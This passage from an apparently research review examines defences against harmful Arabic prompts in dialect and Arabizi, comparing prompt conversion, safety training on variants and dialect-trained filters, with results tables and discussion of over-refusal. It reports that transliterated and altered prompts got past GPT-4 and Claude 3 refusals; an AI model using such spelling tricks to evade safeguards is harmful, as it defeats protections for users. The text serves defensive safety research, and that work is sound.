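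Safety training should therefore include everyday dialect and common Arabizi, even if attackers rarely benefit from them. The case is strongest for developers who advertise that their models serve Arabic speakers in their own dialects, because they are inviting messages of the kind their safety data leaves out.

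## Defences: converting prompts, training on variants and filtering

To defend against harmful prompts in informal Arabic, developers can convert prompts into MSA or English before the model answers, train the model on dialect and Arabizi, or add a separate filter that blocks harmful prompts and answers. Conversion stopped nearly all of GPT-4's harmful answers in what appears to be the only published test of it on harmful Arabic prompts. Filters trained on dialect score well on dialect benchmarks, but their developers report no results for Arabizi. Training the model is the least tested of the three defences. Each defence can also make a chat model worse for people with harmless requests.

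### Converting the prompt first

Al Ghanim and colleagues wrote a system prompt that takes GPT-4 through four steps:

1. decide whether the input is a language or another way of writing one
2. if it is another way of writing one, convert it to the original form
3. translate the result into English, using knowledge of how the language sounds and which words usually occur together
4. answer the translated request in the original language

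They tested it on the 520 transliterated prompts, then repeated the test without the hint about sounds and word combinations in step 3.

| GPT-4, transliteration | No defence | All four steps | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 13.27% | 49.80% | 54.00% |
| Advice | 22.50% | 33.46% | 26.15% |
| Translation | 23.46% | 0.38% | 0% |
| Misunderstanding | 28.65% | 15.58% | 18.27% |
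| Harmful | 12.12% | 0.77% | 1.15% |

Harmful answers fell from 63 to 4. Misunderstandings also fell, so the drop in harmful answers did not come from GPT-4 misunderstanding more requests. Of the answers that engaged with the request, 0.9% were harmful, down from 25.3%. That is lower than the 2.6% for the same requests in MSA with no defence, probably because step 3 converts the request to English, where GPT-4 refused most reliably.

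Removing the hint raised the number of harmful answers only from 4 to 6. The hint did prevent some errors in which GPT-4 restored the Arabic correctly and then mistranslated it into English.

The researchers tested the system prompt only on GPT-4, an old model, and only with transliteration, a rarely used form. They did not try it on Arabizi, Claude 3 or harmless requests. Transliteration is easier to convert than Arabizi because it has a separate symbol for most Arabic letters. Even with the system prompt, GPT-4 misunderstood 81 of the 520 prompts, and a similar error rate on harmless questions would annoy many users.

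### Why replacing letters is not enough

A simple program that swaps each Latin letter for an Arabic one, without a language model, fails on ordinary Arabizi. In *matar*, which Keleg and colleagues cite as ambiguous, the *t* can stand for ت or the heavier ط. Each *a* can be a long vowel, which Arabic script writes as ا, or a short one, which it normally leaves out. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible spellings, including مطر ("rain"), مطار ("airport") and متر ("metre"). A program that always chose ت and ا would produce ماتار, which is not a word.

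A reader chooses the right spelling from context in the sentence, such as a mention of a flight or an umbrella. A converter has to do the same and also work out where the writer comes from, because spellings vary by country. Jayakumar and colleagues describe the general problem as information loss, which no fixed table of letters can reliably reverse.

Language models can use context, and the best now convert Arabizi fairly well. For *How Well Do LLMs Understand Tunisian Arabic?*, seven models converted 100 Tunisian social media comments into Arabic script. The study reports the character error rate:

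character error rate = characters inserted, deleted or replaced ÷ characters in the correct text

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate, 0.15, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.19. GPT-4o mini scored 0.26. Mixtral 8×22B scored 1.29 and Qwen 3 scored 3.16. Rates can exceed 1 because a model that writes far too much text can make more errors than there are characters in the correct text.

Gemini's rate works out at about three wrong characters per comment. These could be trivial spelling differences or change the most important word. Some models also replaced Tunisian words with MSA ones, which counts as an error even if the meaning stays the same. The rates are only a rough guide, because one person wrote all the reference answers and Tunisian has no official spelling in Arabic script either. Newer models may do better.

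A model could convert a harmful request accurately and still misjudge it. When the models that converted the comments also had to label them as positive, negative or neutral, Gemini was right 46% of the time and GPT-4o mini 60%.

### What conversion costs users

Conversion adds work to every message, including harmless ones. In the four-step version, the model has to restore the Arabic and translate it before answering. Al Ghanim and colleagues don't report how much delay this caused.

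Any conversion mistake also carries over into the answer, so someone who asks about rain may get advice about an airport. One respondent to the survey by Keleg and colleagues already uses ChatGPT to turn Latin letters into Arabic script and says it "sometimes gets it right".

The answer may also arrive in a script the user did not choose. The system prompt specifies the original language but not the script. Models sometimes switch scripts even without a conversion step. *PingPong* (2026), a benchmark of mixed-language conversations, found that several models sometimes summarised Algerian Arabizi conversations in Arabic script, which some users cannot read.

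A service could avoid most of these problems by converting a copy of the message, checking that copy for harm, and letting the chat model answer the original. A conversion error could then cause a wrong refusal or a missed one, but it would not make an allowed answer worse. No published test of this arrangement on Arabizi appears to exist.

### Training on variants

An alternative is to add romanised, dialect and mixed examples to the model's safety training. Al Ghanim and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Their altered prompts got past some of Claude 3's refusals, and they expect similar changes to defeat a model trained on transliteration or Arabizi.

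They propose adversarial training in MSA instead, which means training the model on prompts deliberately altered to get past its refusals. They reason that GPT-4 often seemed to convert a prompt before answering it, and that bad conversions led to some of the harmful answers. A model with a better grasp of how Arabic words sound and combine would recover the real request and refuse it.

They did not train a model to test this. They present the system prompt as a stand-in for such training, but the prompt tests conversion. GPT-4 refused more often when told to work out the meaning first, but that result does not show whether training in MSA would teach a model to do this without being told.

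The closest evidence is that ordinary safety training in MSA raised Arabizi refusals by only 5 to 13 percentage points in the five models that Zbib and colleagues trained. Training on adversarial examples might carry over better, but people could still invent new spellings after either kind. In practice, this defence depends on how well a model trained on some people's Arabizi refuses requests in other people's, which no published experiment appears to have measured.

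Experiments on other languages suggest that direct examples help. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) compared safety training in widely used languages alone with a method that also included less common ones. Training in widely used languages alone did worse on both models and both benchmarks, though the difference was sometimes small. With Gemma 2 9B, attacks on one benchmark succeeded only 1.16% of the time after this training, so adding the other languages could have lowered the rate by at most 1.16 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that their method caused excessive refusals. The experiments used different languages in their normal spelling, which is not the same problem as one language in two scripts.

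Jayakumar and colleagues survey training methods that deal with script directly. The simplest adds romanised copies of existing text to the training data. Another trains the model to represent a sentence and its romanised copy similarly. The second looks promising for refusals, because Bin Safi's results suggest that most failures in Arabizi happen when a request never activates the refusal mechanism. But the survey covers language tasks such as translation and does not report any effect on refusals.

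*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training models on entirely harmless examples in new or invented languages weakened their safety behaviour. A developer who adds Arabizi training data only to make a model more fluent should therefore retest its refusals.

### What training costs users

Unlike conversion, training does not slow down each answer, but it can make a model refuse too much or write badly. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found a trade-off in Hausa, a West African language. Supervised fine-tuning produced more refusals of harmful requests and more fluent Hausa, while preference training made refusals more precise but did not encourage fluency. No version tested was safe, helpful and fluent at once. Adding noisier examples improved fine-tuning results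 but made little difference to preference training.

Over-refusal is the bigger worry in Arabizi. If one message in a hundred were harmful, a model with Llama 3's refusal rates after its extra MSA training would refuse about 64 harmless Arabizi messages for every harmful one. Adding harmless Arabizi examples to the training set could reduce over-refusal, and if their answers were also in Arabizi, the model might learn to reply in the form the user chose.

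### Filters trained on dialect

*ArabicDialectSafety* includes a test of filters that check prompts in MSA and five dialects before the prompts reach a chat model. The researchers trained three classifiers on 16,836 labelled prompts and tested them on another 4,810. They also gave 14 examples to each of four general chat models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and asked them to do the same task.

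They report macro-F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. For harmful prompts, precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter flags. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for harmful prompts and the F1 for harmless ones. About 80% of the prompts here are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would be about 80% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44 because its F1 for harmless prompts would be zero.

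| Filter | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| MARBERTv2, fine-tuned | 0.95 |
| Word and letter-sequence counts | 0.93 |
| General multilingual text model | 0.87 |
| Four prompted chat models | 0.70 to 0.74 |

MARBERTv2, a small language model trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, clearly beat the much larger chat models but was only slightly better than a classifier that counts words and short letter sequences. Much of the task therefore seems to consist of recognising particular words, which a change of spelling disrupts.

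MARBERTv2 scored 0.95 to 0.97 in MSA and four of the dialects, but 0.85 in Moroccan. The researchers suggest that its training data contained too little North African Arabic. That doesn't explain why it scored 0.95 in Algerian, which is also North African and has less than half as many examples in the benchmark as Moroccan.

The choice of prompts may explain part of the gap. In Algerian and Palestinian, every harmless prompt concerns adult content and every harmful prompt concerns something else, so a filter could classify them all correctly by topic alone. In Moroccan, harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics. Syrian is the fairest comparison because its topics also overlap. MARBERTv2 scored 0.96 on Syrian, so Moroccan still looks harder.

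### How often a filter blocks harmless messages

The MARBERTv2 filter missed 79 harmful prompts in the test set, about 2% of them, and wrongly flagged 64 of the roughly 970 harmless ones, nearly 7%. If one message in a hundred were harmful, the filter would block about 98 harmful messages and about 650 harmless ones in every 10,000.

Filters could perform worse in real use, as a 2026 competition showed. *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams trained filters on *ArabicDialectSafety* and then ran them on a test set that also included prompts from AraSafe. In the test set, 49% of prompts were harmful, compared with 80% in training. The organisers' baseline scored 0.592. One team combined three Arabic language models, including a version of MARBERT, and scored 0.639. Another team used MARBERTv2, adjusted its threshold for the different share of harmful prompts,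 and scored 0.863.

*AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (Khairallah and Zubiaga, 2026) describes one of the two joint winning filters, which scored 0.984. Khairallah and Zubiaga trained an older Jais model to sort prompts into four groups, by whether they were harmful or harmless and whether they were in MSA or dialect, and added 7,607 harmless MSA prompts from AraSafe. Without the added prompts, the filter scored 0.624 and flagged 6,426 of the 7,809 test prompts, although only 3,851 were harmful. It would have blocked at least 65% of the harmless prompts. Separating MSA from dialect raised the score by only 0.001.

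The winning score probably overstates how well the filter works. The competition's data contain 19,218 harmful prompts, and *ArabicDialectSafety* alone has 19,219, so nearly all the AraSafe prompts in this test were probably harmless. A filter trained on thousands of harmless AraSafe prompts could score well by recognising their style. The dialect results don't have this problem, because the added prompts were in MSA. The filter was 93.6% accurate in Moroccan, its weakest dialect, compared with 87% for MARBERTv2 on what appear to be the same 469 prompts.

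### Filters and Latin letters

Neither the benchmark nor the competition reports results for Arabizi, and Alam and colleagues leave mixed-language prompts to future work. The classifier that counts words and letter sequences would probably fail completely on Arabizi. It was trained on text in Arabic script, so almost nothing in *3ayez wasfet shorbet el 3ads* would match its training data. It would classify nearly every such message the same way, either letting them through or blocking them, depending on its default. MARBERTv2 may have been trained on some Arabizi in tweets, but it had no known Arabizi examples labelled harmful or harmless.

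The Arabic filter FanarGuard has the same gap. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) took their safety examples from English datasets and translated them with Google Translate, partly because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. Four models rated each pair of prompt and answer for harmlessness and for fit with Arab cultural norms, and FanarGuard learned to predict both ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. On five benchmarks translated into Arabic, its two larger versions had an average F1 of 0.82. The researchers give no separate results for dialect or Arabizi. Some prompts in their cultural test came from real users of Fanar and may include dialect, but the researchers do not label it.

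In the same comparison, filters scored lower in a language they were not built for. WildGuard, a filter designed for English, averaged 0.86 in English and 0.57 in Arabic, and MD-Judge fell from 0.85 to 0.29. An Arabic filter could likewise score lower on Arabizi.

Mixing languages may weaken filters less. *Going PLACES* (2026) tested ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, on mixed-language prompts for image generators. For 2.13% of all the prompts, ShieldGemma labelled the mixed version safe but an English translation unsafe. It must have missed a larger share of the harmful prompts this way, since many of the prompts were presumably harmless.

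Another approach is to compare each prompt with stored English examples of attacks, using software that represents meaning across languages. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (2026) found that this worked well for familiar attack templates, even in translation. In a more varied test, it caught only 3.3% to 6.4% of unsafe prompts when the researchers set a very low limit on false alarms. Loosening that limit would catch more unsafe prompts but also flag more harmless ones.

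FanarGuard lets a service choose its own limits. It had an F1 score of 0.88 on an Arabic translation of XSTest, a set of prompts designed to reveal over-refusal. F1 combines missed harm with false alarms, so the score does not show how many harmless users the filter would block. The cultural rating could cause it to block more of them. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat, and an ordinary answer about food safety could score badly because it conflicts with dietary norms.

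Checking the model's answer avoids some of the difficulty with spelling. The three Arabic models tested by Abdelnasser and colleagues answered dialect prompts almost entirely in MSA, and in the examples published by Al Ghanim and colleagues, GPT-4 and Claude 3 answered harmful Arabizi prompts in Arabic script. A filter that checks only the answer would therefore have had ordinary Arabic to process. It could still miss harm, as FanarGuard often did in the audit by Abdelnasser and colleagues. It also can't start until the chat model has written something, so the service must either delay the answer or withdraw text that the user has already begun to read. If models learn to reply in Arabizi, as many users would prefer, the filter will have to process Arabizi as well.
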